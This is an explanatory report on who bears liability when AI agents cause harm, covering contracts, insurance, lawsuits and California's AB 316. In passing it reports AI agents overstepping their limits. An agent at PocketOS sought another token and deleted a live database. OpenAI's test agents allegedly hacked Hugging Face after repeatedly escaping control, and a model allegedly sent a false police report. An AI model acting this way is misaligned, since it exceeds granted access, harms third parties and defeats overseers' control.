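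Google Cloud divides responsibility in a similar way for its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Google secures the infrastructure and the platform, while the customer secures its applications, controls access, monitors for incidents and complies with the law. When Google finds a vulnerability in one of its ready-made software images, it publishes a new version, and the customer has to make sure its own service uses it.

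In May, CoSAI noted that AWS had no AI version of its shared-responsibility model, and AWS still doesn't appear to have published one. *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, which covers AWS's agent platform, repeats the general distinction between security of the cloud and security in the cloud. AWS has also published an AI Security Framework, but it sorts protective measures by the type of AI, the layer where they operate and the stage of the project, without dividing responsibility for them between AWS and the customer.

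AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* recommends a "security box" around the agent, made of fixed rules outside the model that control which tools, operations and data the agent can use. Crane reasoned the same way after the PocketOS deletion. AWS sells such controls but leaves the customer to write the rules.

| Organization | How it divides the work | Who answers for the agent's actions |
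|---|---|---|
| CoSAI | Five layers and eight roles | User at low autonomy, then the application developer, joined by the agent platform at high autonomy |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Five roles and ten layers | Agent Owner |
| Microsoft | Platform, application and usage | Mostly the customer who builds the agent |
| Google Cloud | Google's platform and the customer's applications | Mostly the customer |
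| AWS | Security of the cloud and in the cloud | Mostly the customer |

None of the three companies has adopted CoSAI's idea that an agent platform becomes more accountable as agents become more autonomous, although people from Google and Amazon reviewed the framework. A business that rents an agent platform should expect its supplier's position to resemble the Cloud Security Alliance's model, with the business as owner.

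### Whether a click transfers responsibility

Many agents ask a person to approve risky actions. If an approved action turns out badly, the supplier can point out that the customer agreed to it. How fair this is depends on how closely people read the requests.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, had discussed an earlier figure of 93%. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably routine, and if one in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of all requests. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is stronger evidence of carelessness, because most of them approved a plainly dangerous command.

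Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, looking for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. It found such harm in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those that used its automatic checker. This comparison is less reliable than the experiment because users chose their own settings and may have approved by hand when the work was riskier. Another model also graded the harm.

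Users judge whole plans more critically than individual requests. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than danger, but they show that users read plans. Anthropic has promoted plan approval for this reason. However, a plan can't cover everything an agent later improvises. No plan for the routine job at PocketOS would have mentioned searching for another token.

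AWS warns that when every action needs approval, people approve by reflex and liability shifts to those "placed in a position to fail". It recommends reserving human decisions for actions with serious consequences, such as payments or changes to important live data.

CoSAI's levels can leave it unclear whether the user or the developer is accountable when a user approves an agent's action. At levels 0 and 1, the user is accountable because a person starts or approves every operation. At level 2, the application developer is accountable and must build the approval process. A coding agent that picks its own commands and asks the user to approve each one fits both descriptions.

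A better test is whether the person had a real chance to catch the mistake. Someone who approves a request that explicitly says it will permanently delete a live bookings database and all its backups has taken on much of the responsibility. Someone who approves a line of code containing a volume's identifier, after fifty harmless requests, has taken on very little. The application developer decides how requests are worded and how often they appear, so it should keep a large share of the responsibility when the design makes careful review unlikely.

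According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission requests. Turning off these checks is a single deliberate choice, and it is fairer to hold a user responsible for that than for approving the hundredth request in an afternoon.

Automatic checkers remove the user's approval click. By CoSAI's scale, replacing a person with Anthropic's checker should move accountability towards Anthropic, which supplies both the application and the orchestration layer. But Anthropic says the checker reduces risk without eliminating it, and still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The most dangerous decisions therefore remain with human reviewers, who performed poorly in Anthropic's own experiment. They might do better with fewer and clearer requests, but the experiment didn't test this.

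### Frameworks without legal force

These frameworks bind no one unless a contract or a law adopts them. CoSAI states that its framework does not define the consequences of failing to meet a duty, and leaves enforcement, liability and remedies to regulation, contracts and company policy. CoSAI published the framework outside its parent organization's formal standards process, with a notice that members don't necessarily share the views in it. A court might consult such a framework when deciding what reasonable care required, but wouldn't have to follow it.

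CoSAI therefore wants organizations to write the assignments of responsibility into their agreements with suppliers in the first month of adopting the framework. A large bank may have the bargaining power to do that, but a small company that signs up for an agent platform online usually has to accept the supplier's standard terms.

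## What contracts and insurance do with the loss

The standard terms for a model, a framework and a cloud account leave the customer with nearly all the loss if its agent does serious damage. Commercial suppliers limit their liability to about a year's fees, and an agent can destroy much more than that in seconds.

A hypothetical wholesaler uses an agent to tidy up its order records. The agent calls a commercial model, runs on an open-source framework under the MIT license, and works on a database rented from a large cloud host. The wholesaler pays $6,000 a year for the model and $24,000 a year for hosting. The agent deletes current orders along with the old ones. The wholesaler spends $80,000 rebuilding its records, loses $270,000 in profits and pays $150,000 in compensation to retailers, for a total loss of $500,000.

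### What the suppliers promise

The table compares Anthropic's Commercial Terms of Service, the May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement, the MIT license, and AWS's Customer Agreement (2026). OpenAI replaced its agreement in January 2026, but the cap appears to be the same.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | MIT license | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty of quality | None | The service matches its documentation | None | None |
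| Cap on liability | 12 months' fees | 12 months' payments, except for gross negligence or willful misconduct | No liability at all | 12 months' payments for the services at fault |
| Losses excluded | Indirect losses, including lost profits and data | Indirect losses, including lost profits | All | Indirect losses, lost profits, the value of the customer's content |
| Indemnity for the customer | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | None | Intellectual property claims |

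"As is" terms mean that the customer accepts the product with its faults. OpenAI's warranty is a partial exception. If its documentation said that an agent would ask before every purchase and the agent didn't, the customer could claim that OpenAI had broken a promise. A claim over a bad decision by the model would be harder to make, because OpenAI doesn't promise accurate output.

The MIT license, which covers LangChain and LangGraph, lets anyone use, change and sell the code, and disclaims all liability. The disclaimer is fair to an unpaid volunteer, but it also protects a well-funded company that gives away a framework and earns money from related products.

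Anthropic and AWS cover agents through general clauses that make customers responsible for all activity under their accounts. AWS's clause applies whether or not the customer authorized the activity, unless AWS's own breach caused it. It therefore wouldn't help the wholesaler to point out that nobody told the agent to delete current orders. AWS also expects customers to make their own backups.

The section on agents in OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, makes the customer responsible for what agents do on its behalf. The customer must set appropriate limits, review the agents' actions, and monitor its accounts for mistaken payments. This is a demanding standard, because people buy agents so that they don't have to watch them. In Anthropic's study, paid testers approved a plainly dangerous command, which suggests that many customers will fall short.

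### Where the $500,000 goes

Suppose the wholesaler proves that the model developer and the host were both at fault, and each pays its full cap. The wholesaler recovers $30,000, and the framework's maintainers owe nothing. The wholesaler bears the other $470,000, or 94% of the loss. The caps are the same whether the deletion began with the model's misreading, a bug in the framework or a missing delay at the host.

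Even $30,000 is optimistic, because the wholesaler would first have to show that each supplier broke a promise or was negligent, and "as is" terms contain few promises. Exclusions could then defeat any remaining claims. AWS owes nothing for the value of a customer's content, and it could argue that this value includes the cost of rebuilding the records. Anthropic lists lost data among indirect losses, and lawyers could disagree about whether the cost of restoring it is a direct loss.

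Finding out would rarely be worthwhile, because Anthropic sends disputes to arbitration and bars class actions. The wholesaler would have to pursue its claim alone, for at most $6,000, even if the same fault had hurt thousands of other customers.

The next table changes one fact at a time. The beta row uses Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, which limit liability for trial versions to $1,000 or a year's fees, whichever is lower.

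| Change to the example | Most the suppliers could owe | Least the wholesaler keeps |
|---|---|---|
| None | $30,000 | $470,000 (94%) |
| Only the model developer is at fault | $6,000 | $494,000 (98.8%) |
| The agent fails after one month's use | $2,500 | $497,500 (99.5%) |
| A quarter of the hosting fees were for the service at fault | $12,000 | $488,000 (97.6%) |
| The model was a beta version | $25,000 | $475,000 (95%) |
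| The wholesaler negotiated caps of five times its yearly fees | $150,000 | $350,000 (70%) |
| The model developer was grossly negligent, under OpenAI's 2025 terms | $500,000 | Nothing |

A cap based on fees bears little relation to the damage an agent can cause. It is also lowest for new customers, whose permissions and backups have had the least testing. The wholesaler's fees would have to be almost 17 times as high for the standard caps to cover the whole loss.

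Gross negligence would change the result most, but it means carelessness far beyond an ordinary mistake and is hard to prove. Anthropic's terms have no exception for it, but they apply only as far as the law permits. California law, which governs Anthropic's contracts with American customers, doesn't let a company exempt itself from liability for fraud or willful injury.

### Why suppliers cover copyright and not deletions

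An indemnity is a promise to pay for claims that a third party brings against the other party to the contract. The intellectual property indemnities from Anthropic, OpenAI and AWS are not subject to their liability caps. If the $500,000 were a court judgment for copying a protected work in the agent's output, the model developer might have to pay all of it. Anthropic excludes claims that arise from combining its output with technology it didn't supply, so it could dispute its duty to pay when an agent runs on someone else's framework. The AWS Service Terms (2026) limit the indemnity for AI output to a list of AWS services, including the Nova models.

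Indemnities of this kind cover outsiders' claims, so they wouldn't pay for the wholesaler's own lost records. None of the three companies offers to cover outsiders' claims over an agent's destructive actions either. Copyright risk comes largely from the training data, which the developer chose and the customer can't inspect, and one legal defense can serve many customers. The cost of a destructive action, by contrast, depends on what the customer connected to the agent. The same mistaken tool call might delete a test file at one company and every open order at another. A customer with full protection would also have less reason to keep backups.

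These are good reasons for caution, but not for refusing all protection. Suppliers can make protection conditional on care, as OpenAI does by withholding its output indemnity from customers who disabled its safety features. A developer could offer to cover losses from deletions, up to a fixed sum, for customers who limited the agent's credentials and kept an outside backup.

### Claims from outsiders

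The retailers never agreed to these terms, and a contract generally binds only the parties to it. A retailer could sue the host for negligence, and the cap in the wholesaler's contract wouldn't limit the claim. But courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses when the person suing has no contract with the defendant. Consumers have separate rights under product liability law.

Even if a claim against a supplier succeeds, the wholesaler may have to pay. AWS requires customers to indemnify it against third-party claims over their use of its services. OpenAI's 2025 agreement requires the same for claims about applications customers build. Neither obligation has a cap. If the retailers won $150,000 from the host, the host could try to recover that sum and its legal costs from the wholesaler. Anthropic requires a narrower indemnity, which covers claims about data the customer supplied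 and uses that break Anthropic's rules.

### Buying everything from one company

Some companies sell the model, the orchestration layer and the hosting together. Their customers don't have to prove which component failed, because the supplier has nobody else to blame. The liability cap may also be higher. If the wholesaler paid all $30,000 to one company on terms like Anthropic's, that company could owe up to $30,000 for a fault in the model alone, instead of $6,000. AWS counts only payments for the services at fault, so buying everything from AWS might not raise the cap much.

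Buying a bundle doesn't make the supplier responsible for the agent's conduct. OpenAI's clause on agents applies to its own products. AWS makes the customer "solely responsible" for any transactions and disputes in its preview service that lets agents make payments. The Coalition for Secure AI proposes that the agent platform share accountability for highly autonomous agents, but neither contract does this.

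A customer who receives a single bill may also be relying on two suppliers. Under AWS's Service Terms, other companies' models on its Bedrock service come with separate terms. AWS sells another product, Claude Platform on AWS, which is subject to Anthropic's terms. Anthropic disclaims responsibility for Bedrock and for Google's Vertex AI. After a failure, a customer who bought access to Claude through AWS could find the two companies blaming each other.

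### Exclusions for AI

Insurance could cover the remaining $470,000, but many insurers are unsure whether they want this risk. Ordinary liability policies may cover AI because they don't mention it. The law firm Fenwick compares this with "silent cyber", the period when general policies could cover computer attacks without mentioning them. Insurers later excluded those attacks and sold separate cyber policies.

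In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. The definition of generative AI quoted in Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* includes any trained model that can create text or code, so it would probably include the model in an agent.

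These exclusions would make little difference to the wholesaler, because general liability insurance pays for claims by other people and the standard American policy already doesn't count electronic data as tangible property. In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced a much wider exclusion that applies to almost any use or development of AI. It is meant for policies such as errors and omissions insurance, which pays when clients sue over faulty professional work. An accountant whose agent files incorrect tax returns could lose cover entirely.

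It isn't clear how common these exclusions are. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO wording, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting it. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers would charge extra for AI risks instead of excluding them, because a broad exclusion makes a policy harder to sell. Courts had not yet decided a leading case on how to interpret the exclusions.

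Cyber insurance is also a poor fit, because insurers designed it largely around break-ins. An agent that deletes records with a valid credential, as at PocketOS, hasn't broken in. BNN Bloomberg's *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) names MSIG, QBE and Beazley among the insurers reviewing their wording. They have to decide, for example, whether an autonomous system can count as an attacker.

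### New policies and the evidence they require

Some insurers, including Munich Re, AXA XL and Armilla, now sell cover specifically for AI risks, such as models that perform badly or invent facts. In November 2026 Cowbell launched a policy for small and medium-sized American businesses that use agents. The policy can pay when an agent exceeds its authority or acts without a required approval (Bacudo, 2026, *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*). It covers the business's own losses as well as claims by others. In one of Cowbell's examples, an agent misreads approval statuses and pays for canceled orders, and a supplier goes into liquidation before returning the money.

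This kind of policy is triggered by what the agent did, so it largely avoids the need to find the faulty component. The wholesaler would still have to check the details, because the costs that Bacudo lists include investigation, direct transaction losses and runaway usage charges, but not specifically the rebuilding of deleted records. Cowbell sells the policy on a "non-admitted" basis, which generally means that state regulators haven't approved its wording or price, and that a state guarantee fund won't pay claims if the insurer fails.

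Cowbell assesses applicants on how they monitor their agents, what authority the agents have, and what controls apply. After a loss, a business that says its agent skipped a required approval needs records showing that the rule existed and that nobody gave the approval. A deployer that saves no traces may therefore pay more for insurance and find it harder to collect.

Harbor, a San Francisco startup, plans to monitor every agent a customer runs, block bad calls and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Harbor would lose its own money if its filter failed, whereas a supplier on standard terms risks at most a year's fees.

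Insurance usually spreads the loss among deployers through their premiums rather than moving it back to the suppliers. An insurer that pays a claim can normally take over the deployer's right to sue the suppliers, but it is bound by the same liability caps.

### Whether the deployer should bear the loss

The case for leaving the loss with the deployer is that the deployer controls what the agent can access. The wholesaler knew what its order records were worth, and could have denied the agent permission to delete them or kept a copy elsewhere. The model developer didn't know what the records were worth or that the agent could delete them. If developers had to cover such losses, they would raise prices for everyone, so careful customers would help pay for losses caused by careless ones.

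The size of that increase depends on how often agents cause such losses. If one customer in 1,000 lost $500,000 each year, full cover would cost the model developer an average of $500 per customer, about 8% of the wholesaler's fee. If one in 100 did, it would cost $5,000 per customer and the fee would nearly double. One faulty model update could also affect thousands of customers in the same week, and the combined losses would be difficult for either a developer or an insurer to absorb.

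The first point in the case against is that a small wholesaler lacks the bargaining power to negotiate a higher cap. It also gains little by shopping around, because the main suppliers offer such similar terms. Its acceptance of those terms is therefore weak evidence that the allocation is sensible.

Hidden defects are a stronger objection. No customer could have found the compiler bug that made Anthropic's servers drop the most probable word in August 2025. If that bug had caused an agent to delete a database, the standard cap on liability would have applied, just as it would if the customer had left a powerful access token in a readable file. Suppliers have a reason to prevent such defects to protect their reputations, but their contracts give them very little additional reason.

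Deployers should probably still bear the losses that result from the access they grant, while suppliers accept much higher liability caps for faults that customers can't detect. Telling these losses apart would require evidence that suppliers often hold, so contracts would also have to oblige them to share it after an incident. OpenAI's 2025 agreement slightly expands supplier liability by letting customers claim indirect losses, such as lost profits, if OpenAI breaches its security commitments, though normally still only up to a year's payments.

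## Court cases and California's ban on blaming the AI

Injured third parties aren't bound by those caps and can sue under the general law. Courts have decided few such cases about AI, and most of the rulings came before anyone had proved what happened. The claims in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, *Mobley v. Workday*, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Amazon v. Perplexity* were each against a different party.

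| Case | Party it reached | What the court or tribunal decided | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt | Air Canada, the deployer | Air Canada was liable for its chatbot's false statement | Final decision |
| Mobley | Workday, a software vendor | Claims against Workday as its customers' agent may proceed | Pleadings |
| Garcia | Google, the alleged supplier of a component | Claims against Google may proceed | Pleadings, then a settlement |
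| Amazon | The user, rather than Perplexity | Amazon probably can't show that Perplexity "accessed" its computers | Preliminary injunction lifted; case continues |

Only the first is a finding of liability. When a defendant asks a court to dismiss a claim on the pleadings, the judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether the law would then allow the claim, so a plaintiff can win at that stage without proving those allegations.

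### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on Air Canada's website said customers could buy an ordinary ticket and claim the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days. Another page of the site correctly said Air Canada gave no such refunds after travel. When Air Canada refused to pay, Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes.

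Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected this, holding that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another.

The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline owed its customers a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal didn't say how much care would have been enough, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might still have a defense. It also didn't consider whether the chatbot's developer was responsible, because Moffatt had sued only the airline. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit sees the case as a sign that companies won't be able to disclaim responsibility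 for AI tools they chose to deploy. That is probably right, although the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts.

### Workday as its customers' agent

In law, an agent is a person or company that agrees to act for another, the principal, under the principal's control. Software is neither a person nor a company, so an AI agent isn't a legal agent. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to apply agency rules anyway and ask whether the deployer had authorized what the AI did.

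Suppose a business tells its AI agent to reorder paper when stocks run low, and the agent buys a $3,000 printer. The business gave no actual authority for that purchase. But if it had previously let the agent buy various equipment from the same shop, the shop could argue that the agent had apparent authority, because the business's own conduct made the order look authorized. The business might also ratify the purchase by knowingly keeping and using the printer.

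*Mobley v. Workday* concerns an agent in the ordinary legal sense, in this case a company. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and got none of them. He sued Workday for race, age and disability discrimination. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in northern California, let claims proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. Mobley alleged that the employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday, whose software rejected some applicants and recommended others. Lin distinguished this from software that only applies an employer's criteria by rote. She rejected a second theory, that Workday was an employment agency.

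Lin treated Workday itself as an agent, though Frankfurt Kurnit describes the ruling as treating Workday's tools as the agent. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Lin did not find in either ruling that the software discriminates, and Workday denies that it does.

The theory depends on anti-discrimination laws that define "employer" to include an employer's agents, so it wouldn't automatically make Cursor liable for deleting PocketOS's database. Even under this theory, applicants could still sue the employers for the same rejections.

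### Google as the supplier of a component

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in Florida after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on the company's app, Character.AI. Former Google engineers had founded the company, and Garcia sued Google too, alleging that it had contributed the technology behind the app's language model.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in the conversations. She also let the product liability claims against Google proceed. Under the usual American rule, a company that supplies a component is liable if the component itself is defective. It can also be liable if it took a substantial part in building the component into the finished product and that work made the product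 defective. Conway held that Garcia had alleged enough about Google's part in that work.

A model developer that sells the same model to every customer would have a better defense against this second kind of claim than one that sends engineers to help build the customer's agent. The outcome of the first kind is harder to predict, because every language model sometimes makes mistakes and courts haven't decided what makes one defective. This case won't resolve that question, and no jury will decide whether Google was responsible, because the parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle.

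### Whose access it is when an agent shops on Amazon

The fourth dispute concerns an agent that acts on another company's systems. Comet, a web browser made by the AI startup Perplexity, runs on the user's computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. If the user asks for a product on Amazon, the Assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on how to navigate the site. Before the launch, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's agents were not allowed in the store. Amazon could have blocked the Assistant if it had identified itself to websites as an agent, but Perplexity chose not to have it do so.

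Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. The federal claim required Amazon to show, among other things, that Perplexity had intentionally accessed its computers without authorization. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order lasting until trial. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the order barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the data the agents had obtained. Chesney reasoned that the Assistant had the users' permission but not Amazon's. In a comment included in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, the lawyer Kieran McCarthy called this "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the law to agents.

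The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the injunction during the appeal, so it never took lasting effect. On 4 August the court canceled it and sent the case back to Chesney. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Smith (2026), writing for the three judges, found that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers. On the evidence so far, the user accesses them, using the Assistant as a tool.

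Smith gave three main reasons. First, the federal law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or company, so the Assistant can't be the one accessing it. Second, access means entering a computer system, and Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. Receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not, by themselves, amount to entering. Third, the law is mainly criminal, so courts resolve real ambiguity in the defendant's favor. Amazon's interpretation might have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity. The California claim failed for much the same reason, even though the state's definition of access may be broader.

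Amazon's best argument was that Perplexity's servers direct the Assistant. A user who asks for running shoes doesn't choose which links to click, so attributing every click to the user is a little artificial. Amazon relied on a 2016 case in which the same court held Power Ventures liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. Smith replied that the earlier judges had assumed access without discussing it.

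The reasoning also seems to depend on where the software runs. Requests from OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent come from its hosted virtual computer, not from the user's laptop. A shopper could order the same shoes with the same instruction through a hosted agent or one running on the laptop, but the hosted agent's supplier would find it harder to deny entering the shop's computers. That distinction makes sense for a law about breaking into computers, but it would be a strange basis for deciding who pays when an agent orders 20 pairs by mistake.

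Smith's ruling does not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the Assistant does, or what would happen if new evidence showed that Perplexity had more control over it. Amazon can still restrict agents through its terms of service with customers. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported that Amazon asked a larger group of the court's judges to reconsider. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Neither company has won the lawsuit itself.

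### What California's AB 316 forbids

A California statute would bar Air Canada's argument about its chatbot. Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. As Frankfurt Kurnit explains, the defendant may not argue in its defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

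Those verbs cover most of the parties behind an agent. The model developer developed an AI, a company that retrains the model for its own purposes has modified one, and the deployer and the business that runs the orchestration layer both use one. A host such as Railway, which only received the command that deleted PocketOS's data, may fall outside the law. Railway could still tell a California court that the customer's agent had acted on its own, though it would have to defend deleting the data without a delay.

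The section expressly preserves other defenses. A defendant may still present evidence on causation, foreseeability, and the comparative fault of other people or companies. The table applies this to the invented agent that paid a hotel $40,000 instead of $400, and assumes that the employer sues its suppliers.

| A supplier's argument | Allowed? | Type of defense |
|---|---|---|
| The agent decided by itself to send the money | No | The AI acted autonomously |
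| An employee had separately approved $40,000, so the same payment would have gone out anyway | Yes | Causation |
| Nobody could have expected this kind of misreading | Yes | Foreseeability |
| The employer gave the agent a credential with no spending limit | Yes | Comparative fault |

A lawyer who can't argue that the agent acted autonomously can still argue, from the same evidence, that its action was unforeseeable. But the defendant then has to discuss what it knew about its agent and how it acted on that knowledge, instead of relying on the agent's independence. This defense is harder to make when developers have published their models' failings, as Anthropic had before the PocketOS deletion.

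AB 316 doesn't create a new right to sue or make anyone liable without fault, and California still divides a loss among defendants under its ordinary rules. Suppose an agent that manages an apartment building turns off the heating in winter and a tenant falls seriously ill. The tenant has $60,000 in medical bills, and a jury awards another $40,000 for pain and suffering. It finds the landlord 50% at fault, the orchestration layer's developer 30% and the model developer 20%.

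Under a California law from 1986, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, so the tenant can collect the full $60,000 for those bills from any of the three. For pain and suffering, each defendant owes only its own share, which is $20,000, $12,000 or $8,000. If the orchestration layer's developer is bankrupt, the tenant can still recover all the medical bills from the other two but loses the developer's $12,000 share for pain and suffering. AB 316 has no formula for dividing fault, so the jury has to decide each defendant's percentage from the evidence.

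### The lawsuits over OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Comparative fault is much less useful to a company that supplied every part of the agent. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that AI agents it was testing had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and related software. OpenAI had trained the models, run the agents and set their tasks, so it was the model developer, operator and deployer.

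A public interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI in a California state court on 29 September. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that the nonprofit accused OpenAI of failing to rein in hundreds of agents that it knew were out of control. The state was already investigating, and the next day the California Attorney General's office announced a formal demand for information in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November.

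The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days. It says OpenAI missed or ignored earlier warning signs and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. It also alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, and that OpenAI has since admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations.

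OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He also said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, had strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

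That reply could help OpenAI, because if other labs tested their models in much the same way, this is some evidence that OpenAI took reasonable care, although courts can find that a whole industry has been careless. It could also hurt OpenAI, because a danger that every major lab has identified is hard to call unforeseeable. The California Attorney General's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. The office is preparing for the foreseeability defense, which AB 316 allows.

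Bonta relies on two legal theories. The first is California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices and allows the state to seek up to $2,500 per violation. The total depends on what counts as a violation. If each loss of control were one violation, 80 of them would cost OpenAI at most $200,000, which is trivial for the company. The limit would rise to $2.5 billion if a million customers were misled about safety and each counted as a violation.

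The state's second theory is public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with something the whole community shares, in this case the safety of computers connected to the internet. Courts have disagreed about how far to extend this old idea. In 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld a ruling that former makers of lead paint had to pay to clean up homes because they had promoted the paint despite knowing the danger. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids.

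These theories don't require the defendant to have supplied the product to someone, as a product liability claim normally does. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office, states that OpenAI "released" the experimental model. But California's complaint describes a model still in testing, and if that is right, OpenAI had not yet sold the model that harmed Hugging Face.

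In November four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* lists other alleged incidents, such as a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The nonprofits may struggle to show that they can sue, since the Unfair Competition Law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge.

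Neither the state nor the four nonprofits ask for compensation for Hugging Face. Any penalties would go to public authorities, and the court orders would concern OpenAI's future conduct. The state can name the right defendant without finding the part that failed, as a buyer can when one supplier sold the whole bundle, but it still has to prove that OpenAI acted unlawfully.

### Negligence and strict liability

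Lawyers mainly disagree about whether a company should pay for harm caused by an agent only if the company was careless. Under negligence, the injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, broke it, and so caused the harm. Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI over ChatGPT, filed in June, pleads both, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

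The economist Steven Shavell explained a central difference between the two rules in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Suppose an agent would cost outsiders an average of $1,000 a year. A $300 safeguard would reduce this to $200, and a second $300 safeguard would reduce it to $100. Only the first saves more than it costs. Under negligence, a company that buys the first has taken reasonable care and owes outsiders nothing, so they bear the remaining $200. Under strict liability, the company buys the same safeguard and also pays the $200.

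So the amount of care is the same under both rules, but the decision to use the agent may differ. If the agent earns the company $400 a year before these costs, the company makes a $100 profit under negligence and a $100 loss under strict liability. Strict liability gives the better result here because the agent's full cost, including the harm to outsiders, is $500. But if the agent also brings the public $200 of benefits that the company can't charge for, it is worth running, and the company would still lose money on it under strict liability and stop using it.

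Donald Hawthorne, a practicing lawyer, asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the harm agents do to third parties. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil goes further in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), arguing that courts should treat the development of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. Companies that blast with explosives are strictly liable under this category.

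The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, sets two conditions for treating an activity as abnormally dangerous. The activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. An agent that files expenses meets neither condition. Testing models that can hack, with their safeguards removed, is uncommon, but stolen data may not count as the physical harm that the first condition requires.

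Ryan Calo of the University of Washington doubts that courts will adopt strict liability under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. He told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*) that negligence can still push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. Ryan Abbott's *The Reasonable Computer* (2018) argues for negligence because, if a machine does a job more safely than a person, holding its supplier to a stricter standard than the person discourages replacing the person and so preventing accidents. This argument assumes that the machine is safer, which a deployer would have to show for its own agent and task.

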